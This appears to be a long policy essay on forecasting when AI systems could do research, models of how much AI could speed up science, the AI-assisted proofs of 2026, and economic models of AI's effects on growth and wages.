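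In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement had sped up his company's recent work, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. He may have meant the models that followed Argon. But a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, particularly when the speaker's laboratory is trying to catch up with its rivals.

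OpenAI's own output figure is modest. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the best models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the index kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, while Epoch estimated a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, but the two periods overlap and the two versions of the index may differ.

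### The forecasts of 2026

Many forecasts that draw on this evidence are far earlier than 2047. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data in which the company's model Claude leads its research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. For a report published in October 2026, the firm Gladstone AI consulted specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within three to twelve months, according to iXBT. These people see the most evidence, but their employers benefit when others believe these forecasts.

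The AI Futures Project, which is independent of the laboratories, gives somewhat later dates. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo and colleagues present this scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, so 2030 is not a median forecast.

The same group has also compared events with *AI 2027*, its earlier scenario. Todd cites the group's estimate that the world has moved 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario did. At that pace, an event that the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after its publication, would happen between the middle of 2027 and early 2028.

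### How forecasters have scored

Todd compared forecasts from many groups with 18 months of progress and found that nearly all had expected too little of it. Superforecasters, who have the best records on questions about world politics, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. It would have been accurate to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

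Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

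The forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Some also did well on technical questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a set of predictions for the end of 2025 and found that most of the medians were fairly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median was 20 percentage points too low.

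Much of the difference comes from how much weight forecasters gave to the faster trend that began in 2024. In early 2025, nobody could be sure it would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so his forecasts were too low, as were those of people who gave it even less weight.

### Why success on short questions proves little about long ones

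The speed of AI progress affects the answers to all twenty questions about mathematics, coding and revenue. Somebody who guessed that progress would be fast would have done well on nearly all of them. A high score may therefore reflect one good guess instead of twenty, which is a problem for anyone who wants to choose forecasters by their scores.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes two ways to interpret the failures. Some experts see them as one large correlated error, the kind even good forecasters sometimes make, and expect progress to return to its usual speed. Others think the usual method is wrong for AI. Superforecasters normally start from how often similar events have happened and adjust slightly. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. People who reasoned from a general theory, such as scaling laws, did better,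 although that approach usually does worse in other fields. A few years of data cannot show which interpretation is right.

Long-range forecasts have almost no track record. Researchers do not want to wait decades to score an experiment, and *Astral Codex Ten* identifies only one promising study of forecasts over 25 years. Errors also grow as forecasts look further ahead. Projections from the two growth rates for METR's time horizon differ by a factor of three after one year and by a factor of nearly 30 after three. Long discussion may not produce agreement. In one tournament, superforecasters and AI experts spent months trying to persuade one another about the risks of AI and still disagreed substantially.

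A forecaster who predicts every benchmark result correctly can still be wrong about when AI researchers will arrive, because the last missing ability may be one that no benchmark measures, such as judging which idea is worth a year of work. Progress on benchmarks could also slow just as AI becomes able to replace researchers.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts that AGI is near can bring it closer. When a company's leaders make such a forecast, investors give them more money, which buys more computing power and speeds up the work. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend about $205 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies that invest the most also tend to make the boldest forecasts, so their spending is not independent evidence that informed people expect rapid progress. Some companies may invest only because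 they fear that a competitor will get there first.

Publishing measurements of AI progress can also shorten timelines. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal of evidence from METR's report partly on the grounds that publishing the causes of the speed-up might give others "a road map" to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Such removals leave the public with less information about timelines.

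A forecast can also delay the event it predicts. If a warning that superintelligence will arrive in 2030 persuades governments to slow development, and superintelligence does not arrive that year, the warning will look mistaken even though it worked. To judge the forecast fairly, people need to know what the forecaster assumed about policy. *AI 2040* makes its assumptions clear by giving one date with government action and another without it.

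Conditional forecasts of this kind are more useful to a government than a single date, but they are harder to make and interpret. Suppose forecasters say that AI researchers are more likely to arrive by 2030 if Congress passes a strict AI law. The law need not be the cause, since Congress might be more likely to pass one if AI were already advancing alarmingly fast. AI forecasting systems now match the best people on ordinary questions, but when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions about a year ago, they did significantly worse.

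### A range of dates instead of one

Forecasters most often report a timeline by its median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, but a planner needs to know more. The two forecasts below use invented numbers and have the same median, the end of 2034.

| When AI researchers arrive | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2029 | 5% | 30% |
| 2030 to 2034 | 45% | 20% |
| 2035 to 2041 | 40% | 15% |
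| After 2041, or never | 10% | 35% |

Suppose a testing agency will take three years to build, starting at the end of 2026. The chance that AI researchers arrive before it is ready is one in twenty under forecast A and nearly one in three under forecast B, but a minister who hears only "2034" cannot tell which applies.

Someone might hold Forecast B if they think present methods will either work soon or fail until researchers find a fundamentally new idea. Its median falls between those two periods, when arrival in any single year is fairly unlikely under the forecast. The most likely date can also be much earlier than the median, and *AI 2027* described the course of events its creators thought most likely.

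The two forecasts also change differently as time passes. If AI researchers have not arrived by the end of 2029, forecast A's median moves by only about six months, to the middle of 2035. Forecast B's median moves to the end of 2041, because much of its probability was on an early arrival that did not happen. A government would therefore learn much more from three years without their arrival if it used forecast B than if it used forecast A.

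Forecasts probably need wider ranges than people give them. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, asked readers of his website for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI. On one question, about how well AI would do in programming contests by 2027, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could contain the answer. A forecaster who widens a range but keeps the same median gives more probability to both an early and a late arrival of highly capable AI researchers.

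A government that commissions a forecast should ask for the chance that highly capable AI researchers will arrive in each period, along with the definition of such researchers and the policies the forecast assumes. How likely arrival in the next few years must be before the government acts depends on how harmful it would be to act too early or too late.

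## How much many AI researchers would speed up science

An early arrival of AI researchers would matter much less if science continued at roughly its present speed. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI would let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten, about ten times the present pace. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, contrast this prediction with Daron Acemoglu's 2024 economic estimates, which left out changes to the process of science because he thought large ones unlikely within ten years.

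Two people who agree on how intelligent the AI will be could still differ this much just because they disagree about how much of research is thinking and whether much more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* supports the optimistic view with a calculation that starts with how fast AI research effort could grow. In early 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5 times a year. Together these trends would let companies run 25 times as many AI researchers each year. That is a growth rate of 2,400%, about 600 times the 4% or so at which human research effort grows each year.

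The difference has little effect while AI contributes only a small part of the world's research, but it becomes decisive once AI does as much research thinking as all human researchers combined. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is likely to happen within two decades. From then on, total research effort would grow almost as fast as AI effort.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then estimate how much research effort it would take to make a century of progress in ten years. Ten times as many researchers would not be enough. In nearly every field that economists have studied, each advance takes more work than the last, because researchers make the easier discoveries first. Researchers working at the same time also duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse include both effects in a standard model of economic growth and find that total effort would have to increase at least 600-fold over the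 decade, nearly doubling every year.

By a rough calculation, doing a century of science in ten years would require about 500 times today's research effort by the end. Suppose that science keeps up its present pace only because effort grows by 4% a year. After a century, effort would be about 50 times what it is today. Doing the same work in a tenth of the time would require ten times that. Duplicated work pushes the figure higher.

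Their conservative scenario supplies far more than this. It assumes that training runs stop growing once AI matches human researchers, and that AI does not speed up its own development. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about 10-million-fold in a decade. In their model, that produces more than 300 years of progress. In the aggressive scenario, AI improves itself and effort grows about 100-trillion-fold.

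The calculation so far leaves out the experiments and equipment that research needs. To allow for them, MacAskill and Moorhouse round the required increase up to 1,000-fold and multiply it by ten, which gives 10,000-fold. Even the conservative scenario provides a thousand times that, so their forecasts of AI progress could be much too high without changing the conclusion.

The allowance for experiments is the weakest part of the argument. The factor of ten comes with no supporting measurement, and any such factor assumes that enough extra thinking can always compensate for missing experiments. If a slow step sets a fixed limit on the pace of research, a ten-million-fold increase in thinking won't raise it.

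They have several reasons to expect no such limit. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work planning the most informative experiments and studying old data. In some fields, including materials science and parts of biology, simulations could replace physical tests. Ideas waiting to be tested would also give companies a strong reason to build more laboratories, and eventually to staff them with robots. Finally, they argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computing and other subjects that need few experiments, even without advances in medicine. That may be true of technology as a whole, but it would be little help to a health minister if medicine did not advance.

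### The marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei suggested that economists should study the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much, and how soon, additional intelligence would help with a task. Jones (2025) built a model of this idea in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. Its three main parts are the share of research tasks that machines perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. Machines here include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI.

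The model combines the tasks as follows:

rate of progress = ζ × Z^φ × [average of r^θ over all tasks]^(1/θ)

Z is whatever the research is meant to improve, such as survival from a particular cancer, and r is the output of one task. The number φ determines whether progress gets easier or harder as it accumulates, and ζ is a constant. The strength of the bottlenecks depends on θ. If θ were 1, the bracket would be an ordinary average, and excellent work on one task would make up for poor work on another. Jones assumes that θ is below zero, which gives the weakest tasks more influence.

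His main examples use θ = −1, which makes the bracket a harmonic mean. If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1 and one output becomes infinite, the ordinary average also becomes infinite, but the harmonic mean rises only to 2.

Each research team in the model divides a fixed budget among tasks to make as much progress as possible. As a result, making machines 1% more productive speeds up progress by k%, where k is machines' share of research spending. Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in American and international statistics, so Jones often takes k to be one-third. This overstates machines' share, because the remaining third also pays for buildings and materials. As machines improve, each further 1% improvement speeds up progress by less, because the other tasks increasingly limit it.

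For large improvements, his equation is:

speed-up = [λ^(−b) × k × (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ + ρ(1 − k)]^(−1/b)

Here λ is the factor by which machines become more productive, γ is the share of tasks they perform at the start, and ρ is the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do afterwards. The exponent b equals θ/(θ − 1), which is one-half when θ is −1.

If machines become infinitely productive but take over no new tasks, the first term disappears, ρ is 1, and the speed-up is (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25. If AI can improve only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need equipment such as telescopes, the speed-up is 1.44.

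The results change greatly when AI also takes over human tasks. The table shows results from Jones's equation with θ = −1 and with machines initially doing half of the tasks and accounting for a third of the spending.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up if machines become 100 times as productive | Speed-up if they become infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.25 |
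| 25% | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 59 | 225 |

If an AI does a quarter of the human tasks, going from very good to perfect at them speeds up science only a little more, but taking over another quarter doubles the speed-up. Amodei's tenfold acceleration is possible in this model only if AI takes over slightly more than half of what human researchers do, no matter how many AI geniuses there are.

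Jones's model therefore does not rule out Amodei's forecast. Whether the forecast holds depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do, which will differ between fields. Thinking is nearly all of the work in pure mathematics and software design, while experiments are a large part of drug development and particle physics.

How credible the numbers are depends on θ. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technological fields in 2019 and found a median close to −1. But they compared teams of different people, so the result may not apply to machines. Jones also points out that his computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by nearly as much. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, enormously improved one important task in drug design but did not improve drug design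 as a whole by as much.

These examples are good evidence about machines that take over one task, but much weaker evidence about a machine that could take over most tasks, which is what Amodei describes.

Jones also rejects the argument that fast fields will make up for slow ones. He expects a second set of bottlenecks where research results are combined. A person cured of cancer can still die of heart disease, so making lives much longer requires progress against many illnesses. He thinks raising national output likewise requires progress in many areas.

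### A simple case, and ways around the slow step

The basic point needs much less mathematics. As an illustration, suppose that AI does a share s of the work on a project, m times faster than people did, and that no step can replace another. The speed-up is:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/m)

If AI does 80% of the work on a 100-week project 100 times faster, that part shrinks from 80 weeks to 0.8 weeks, but the other 20 weeks remain. The project then takes 20.8 weeks, which is about 4.8 times as fast. Even if the AI worked instantly, those 20 weeks would remain, so the project could be at most 5 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires s, the share of the work done by AI, to be above 0.9.

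Researchers can often change the slow steps, which the formula treats as fixed. Once AI makes 80% of the work nearly free, a team can spend the savings on the other 20%, perhaps by hiring technicians and running more experiments at once. If the automated work was also 80% of the budget, Jones's equation gives a speed-up of 12.8 instead of 4.8, with a limit of 25 instead of 5. This depends on money being able to buy more of the slow step, as it can when a team needs another laboratory bench but not when it is waiting for a patient's disease to develop.

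Researchers can also redesign the work to need fewer slow steps. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) points out that even where physical experiments limit the pace, AI can compare earlier results with competing hypotheses on a scale no person could manage, and use this to improve the design of the next experiment. If better planning halved the 20 weeks of experiments, the project would take 10.8 weeks, more than nine times as fast as before.

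AI can add slow steps too. If people needed ten extra weeks to check its work, the original project would take 30.8 weeks, and the speed-up would fall from 4.8 to 3.2.

### Questions, ideas, designs and tests

Agrawal and colleagues divide research into four stages: finding a question, forming an idea that might answer it, designing something specific to test, and testing it. In their example, a team needs a drug for a disease caused by a faulty protein. The question is which small molecule would bind to the protein, since none is known to. The idea is to search within one family of molecules. In the design stage, the team picks candidates from that family, and in the testing stage, it checks whether they bind.

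In their model, scientific productivity is the product of productivity at the four stages, so doubling any one of them doubles the total. This is more optimistic than Jones's model, in which improving a single task soon brings little further gain. In drug discovery, for example, if better design raises the share of candidate molecules that work from one in 1,000 to one in 100, a laboratory that tests the same number of molecules will find ten times as many that work. The improvement has to stop eventually, because the success rate cannot exceed 100%, but many searches start far below that.

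AI helps most where there are too many possibilities for people to examine and plenty of data to learn from. Just 30 existing ideas can be combined in more than a billion ways. Agrawal and colleagues think AI's greatest potential so far is in design, and AlphaFold is their main example.

Finding a good question is harder to hand over to AI. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan knew that a defendant's appearance helped to predict whether a judge would order detention before trial, but not which features mattered. Their algorithm altered police photographs to raise the predicted chance of release. People then compared the original and altered pictures and named two differences: how well-groomed the defendants looked and how full their faces were. The algorithm found a pattern that people might never have noticed, but people had to turn it into a hypothesis.

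Agrawal and colleagues assume that human judgement will remain necessary for roughly the next ten years, especially where data are scarce, though they do not rule out AI acquiring such judgement eventually. Their account is a good guide to AI that helps scientists, but it would not fit an AI researcher that could choose its own questions well.

In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes looking for problems that suited Claude and building a toolkit for exact calculations from what he found. He produced 36 manuscripts in 18 fields in three months, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*. The results were often correct but of little scientific interest. An ecologist told him that one finding would probably "be met with a shrug", then helped him turn it into a better model. Schwartz says he can judge Claude's claims in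 physics but tends to accept them in fields he does not know. This is limited evidence, since it is one scientist's experience and was published by the company that makes the model, but it suggests that research can run short of expert attention well before it runs short of ideas.

### The proofs of 2026

Jones expected very capable AI to speed up mathematics more than most subjects, and mathematics has had the most dramatic results. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis,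 which many computer scientists had assumed in order to show that other problems are hard. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Mathematicians can often check such results far more easily than they can find them. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it. OpenAI published its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An AI system can therefore make a huge number of attempts and discard the failures without using laboratory time.

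This is strong evidence against the view that AI can only speed up routine work. It does not yet show how much AI speeds up mathematics as a whole, because companies choose which problems to attempt and famous problems are a small part of the subject. P versus NP, perhaps the best-known problem in theoretical computer science, was still open in early December.

Some leading mathematicians also dispute that solved problems are the right measure of progress. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a proxy for mathematicians' real goal, understanding. Difficult problems have often been valuable because people had to invent new concepts to solve them.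 If AI supplies the answer, people may never develop those concepts.

Experts have sometimes understood new proofs quickly. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. When an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing in November, human experts worked through the proof and understood it. But both results attracted a lot of expert attention. If AI produces thousands of important theorems a year, mathematicians will have to leave most of them unread or rely on AI to explain them.

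How much it matters that people understand a result depends on what they want from the research. Patients can benefit from a safe and effective drug even if nobody knows exactly how it works. In pure mathematics, the explanation is often the main product, so counting solved problems would exaggerate progress.

### Science that has to wait for experiments

Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. If a scientist now does 40 hours of work in 33, they work about 1.2 times as fast.

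In the same survey, about 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. These are scientists' own estimates, and fewer than half reported a growing backlog, but the results fit Jones's model better than one in which progress depends only on the amount of thinking. A longer list of ideas can still be useful if AI helps scientists pick the best ones to test.

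Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, identifies validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that experimental validation remains expensive and slow.

Usage records show which tasks scientists already give to AI. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), about a third of the sessions in the ordinary Claude app were for data analysis and another third for writing. Scientists used it much less for generating ideas and collecting data, the tasks they considered most important. They hardly used it for the fifth of tasks that AI was least able to do, which included most physical work.

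The study also estimates that in statistics and computer science, AI's present abilities would roughly double research output, and automating every non-physical stage would multiply it by up to 15 or 16. These are scenarios that depend on the model's assumptions, not forecasts. Even a company with strong reasons to be optimistic gets more than a tenfold speed-up in these fields only by assuming that AI does all the non-physical work.

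OpenAI's data point the same way. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026) reports that respondents to a related survey of 251 scientists said they completed research tasks nearly twice as fast with ChatGPT. About 45% said they had to spend time checking or correcting its answers. The scientists had chosen to join OpenAI's programme, so they were probably keener on AI than their colleagues. Also, doing some tasks twice as fast does not double the speed of a whole project.

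Counting papers would suggest a much larger speedup. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* describes a study in *Nature* of 41 million papers, in which scientists who used AI tools published three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. Ambitious scientists may be more likely to adopt new tools, so AI may not have caused the whole difference in output. The range of topics under study also shrank by almost 5%, which is a concern. If AI draws researchers towards subjects that already have plenty of data, they can write many more papers and still miss the discoveries that would open up new fields.

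These studies cover AI helping people with part of the job, not large numbers of AI researchers at work. The speed-ups are close to the low end of Jones's table, as his model would predict. If AI learns to run whole projects, the share of tasks it performs could rise quickly, and today's surveys would then be a poor guide to the speed-up.

### What governments could speed up

Public policy controls many of the slow steps. For example, a drug might take 12 years to develop, with four years to find it and eight for trials and approval. If AI makes finding the drug 100 times faster, the total falls to about eight years, a speed-up of 1.5. If trials and approval also take two years less, the total falls to about six years, a speed-up of 2. Those two years are a much larger saving than any further improvement in the AI could bring, which is at most another two weeks.

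Some of the time a trial takes is unavoidable. Testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, unless the regulator accepts an earlier sign such as lower blood pressure. Such signs save time but can be misleading, so regulators need evidence about which ones to trust. Other delays come from recruiting patients, negotiating with hospitals and waiting for officials to read applications. Governments can reduce these delays without lowering the standard of evidence, for example by hiring more reviewers before AI produces a surge of new drugs.

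Drug trials can also share a comparison group. Testing four drugs in separate trials, each with 100 patients on the drug and 100 on the standard treatment, takes 800 people. A single trial with one comparison group takes 500. Without this sharing, volunteers might become the scarcest resource if there were many more drugs to test.

Laboratory capacity takes longer to expand. Companies will build laboratories where they expect to profit, but they have less reason to pay for tests of basic theories or of treatments they cannot patent. Public laboratories that test other people's hypotheses, perhaps with robots doing the repetitive work, could fill part of this gap. They would be useful even if AI improved no further, because many scientists already have more ideas than they can test. But a laboratory that accepts orders over the internet could also help someone develop a biological weapon,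 so it would need to screen its customers and their experiments.

Better access to data could replace some new experiments. Stanford HAI finds that AI's clearest scientific breakthroughs tend to come in fields that already had good data infrastructure. AlphaFold, for instance, learned from protein structures that experimenters had spent decades adding to a public database. Governments could require the scientists they fund to publish data in a form that AI agents can use, including results from failed experiments, which journals rarely print. Researchers could also learn a great deal from medical records, but these are harder to share because patients need protection. A government may have to let researchers analyse the records on secure computers without taking copies away.

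Peer review is already under strain. Persuasion cites a study of more than two million preprints (papers posted before formal review), which found that using language models was associated with posting 36 to 60% more manuscripts. According to Al Bayan, over a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study had used AI to assess manuscripts, although some journals restrict or forbid this. Journals and funders could openly allow AI to do the mechanical part of review, such as checking data and code, as an AI data editor did for 4,452 economics papers in Schwartz's project. Human reviewers would then have more time to decide whether a result matters.

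Funders also influence how scientists use the time that AI saves. A neuroscientist writing in *Persuasion* says that only about 10% of grant applications succeed and that institutions judge researchers largely by publications, citations and grant money. Under those rules, a scientist who saves seven hours a week has good reason to spend them writing another paper. Grants for repeating important experiments and testing neglected hypotheses would give scientists a reason to do that work instead.

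## What faster research would do to growth and jobs

Economists' estimates of how much AI will add to growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to enough to double the economy every few years. The low estimates come from models in which AI makes existing work cheaper, and the high ones from models in which it replaces people in nearly all work, including research. Models in which AI does most tasks, but growth is limited by the few that still need people, give estimates in between.

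### Cheaper versions of existing work

The best-known low estimate comes from Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first circulated in 2024. He calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

The calculation relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a small efficiency improvement in one activity produces a gain to the whole economy equal to the improvement multiplied by that activity's share of output. Acemoglu started from estimates that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the economy, and that companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of that work within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI cuts the labour cost of such tasks by about 27%. Since labour is a little more than half of their total cost, the overall saving on these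 tasks is about 14.4%. The gain to the whole economy is therefore 4.6% of 14.4%, or 0.66%.

Other economists get larger results from similar calculations. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, cite one estimate of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year and another of 0.5 to 1.3. Economists disagree mainly about how many tasks companies will find it worthwhile to automate and how quickly. If AI saved 30% of the cost of half of all tasks, the formula would give a gain of 15% over the decade, enough to more than double recent productivity growth.

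None of these inputs includes new science, because the formula counts only savings on tasks people already do. It would miss a drug for a disease that nobody could treat before. Acemoglu expected little new science of this kind within ten years, but *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that this omits the most important way AI could raise growth, and that even a modest change in how research is done could double productivity growth. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make the omission harder to defend, although a theorem raises productivity only if someone finds a use for it.

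The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust*, an opinion article from October 2026, makes a simpler calculation. Manufacturing, law and banking account for about 20% of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by "only 20 percent". If that took ten years, it would add about 1.8% a year, nearly 30 times Acemoglu's estimate. But people would have to buy twice as much from those industries. If they still bought everything in the same proportions, many of the workers would have to move to other industries, and total output would rise by about 11%.

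### Models with explosive growth

Machines have always needed people to work alongside them, so a factory owner who keeps buying machines without hiring anyone eventually gains very little from each new one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that this would change greatly if AI and dexterous robots could do almost all skilled work. Twice as many machines could then produce twice as much, including more machines.

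Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, calculate how fast such an economy might grow. In their example, a machine produces output worth half its cost each year. They subtract 10% for wear and 4% because people prefer to consume sooner, then divide by 2, which reflects how strongly people want to keep their consumption steady over time. This gives growth of 18% a year, enough to double the economy in a little over four years. The result depends on these numbers, but it depends more on the assumptions that no essential task still requires a person and that the economy does not run short of anything machines cannot make, such as land or minerals.

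In that example growth is fast but steady. It can keep accelerating if AI also automates research, because more output pays for more machines, some of the machines do research, and better technology raises output again. Korinek and Suh show that output in their model would head towards infinity in a finite time once

Γ / [(1 − Φ)(1 − θ)] > 1

Here Γ is the share of research tasks that machines can do, Φ is the share of production tasks they can do, and θ measures how past discoveries affect the next one. A negative θ means that each advance makes further advances harder. If machines can do half of research and θ is zero, the explosion begins once they can do more than half of production. If θ is −2, that threshold rises to 83%. In this model, therefore, even if new ideas become much harder to find, this only delays the explosion.

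Output cannot become infinite, so the model must stop being accurate before that point. Korinek and Suh expect scarce resources to eventually limit both production and research. Their proof also assumes that doing enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other, an assumption many economists reject.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) looks for the equivalent condition in AI research. If doubling the total research done so far more than doubles the supply of automated research labour, growth accelerates. If the supply less than doubles, growth slows. Making AI cheaper to run adds researchers, as population growth once did. Making it more capable raises the limit on what those researchers can achieve without adding more of them.

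Economists also disagree about whether a few slow tasks rule out explosive growth. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), such tasks limit growth in most of the leading models, but a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues allows explosive growth despite them if automation advances fast enough. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* forecasts that AI will add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end. It argues that AI laboratories are short of computing power for experiments, and that millions of automated researchers would need the same chips as their own experiments.

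### Pay while some tasks remain for people, and after

Korinek and Suh mainly study wages. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do each one. As computing power grows, machines can do more complex tasks. The main question is whether human tasks have a maximum complexity, as they might if the brain's computing power is limited, or whether harder ones will always remain.

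| Scenario | Progress of automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grows about 2% a year | Rise roughly in line with output |
| Full automation in 20 years | No tasks remain after year 20 | Eventually grows 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Full automation in 5 years | No tasks remain after year 5 | Takes off earlier | Collapse after about 3 years |
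| Burst of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but some always remain | Keeps growing as investment catches up | Collapse, then start rising again around year 9 |

Automation pushes pay up by making the economy more productive, which raises the value of the work that only people can do. It also pushes pay down by moving people out of the automated tasks and into the remaining ones, where they compete with one another. The upward effect is stronger when machines can do few tasks, but the downward effect is stronger when they can do nearly all of them.

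Wages can switch suddenly from rising to falling as machines take on more tasks. In one example with ten units of machinery for each unit of labour, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% by the time machines can do ten-elevenths (about 91%) of them. At that point there is no longer enough work that only people can do, so some people have to take jobs that machines could do equally well, and pay falls to the cost of using a machine instead.

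Investment can postpone the fall in wages. With 100 units of machinery for each unit of labour, labour would remain scarce until machines could do about 99% of tasks. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which restates the scenarios, stresses that wages can fall even if full automation never comes. Wages later recover in the burst scenario because the stock of machines catches up and labour becomes scarce again.

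If machines can do everything, wages collapse no matter how much is invested. A worker then earns only what it would cost to rent a machine that does the same job. Wages could still grow afterwards if automated research made both machines and people more productive.

Scarce resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh assume that something in fixed supply, such as minerals, receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even if automation continues at its usual pace. And if some people can do more complex tasks than others, a shrinking group at the top may earn more and more while everyone else's pay falls.

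A shortage of chips could delay these effects. When many tasks suddenly become possible to automate, there may not be enough computing power to do them, so people keep their jobs at first. Wages then fall as companies build more datacentres. A calm labour market shortly after an advance in AI is therefore weak evidence that the advance will not affect pay.

The model leaves out unemployment, since everybody finds work at some wage. It also has a single household that owns all the machines, so a fall in wages does not make anyone poor. In the real economy, many people own little besides their ability to work.

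### Weak links

Weak-link models extend the idea of research bottlenecks to the whole economy, which they treat as a chain of tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use this approach to ask how much past automation contributed to American growth. Their answer, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), is around half. (Charles Jones is a different economist from Benjamin Jones, whose model of research also relies on bottlenecks.)

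They find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation's main benefit is moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. But as the machines improve, the price of what they make falls, and people spend more of their income on everything else. *Inference Magazine* notes that agriculture was once 90% of the economy and is now 0.8%. Through this process, which economists call the Baumol effect, sectors that are essential but hard to automate, such as education and health care, come to dominate spending.

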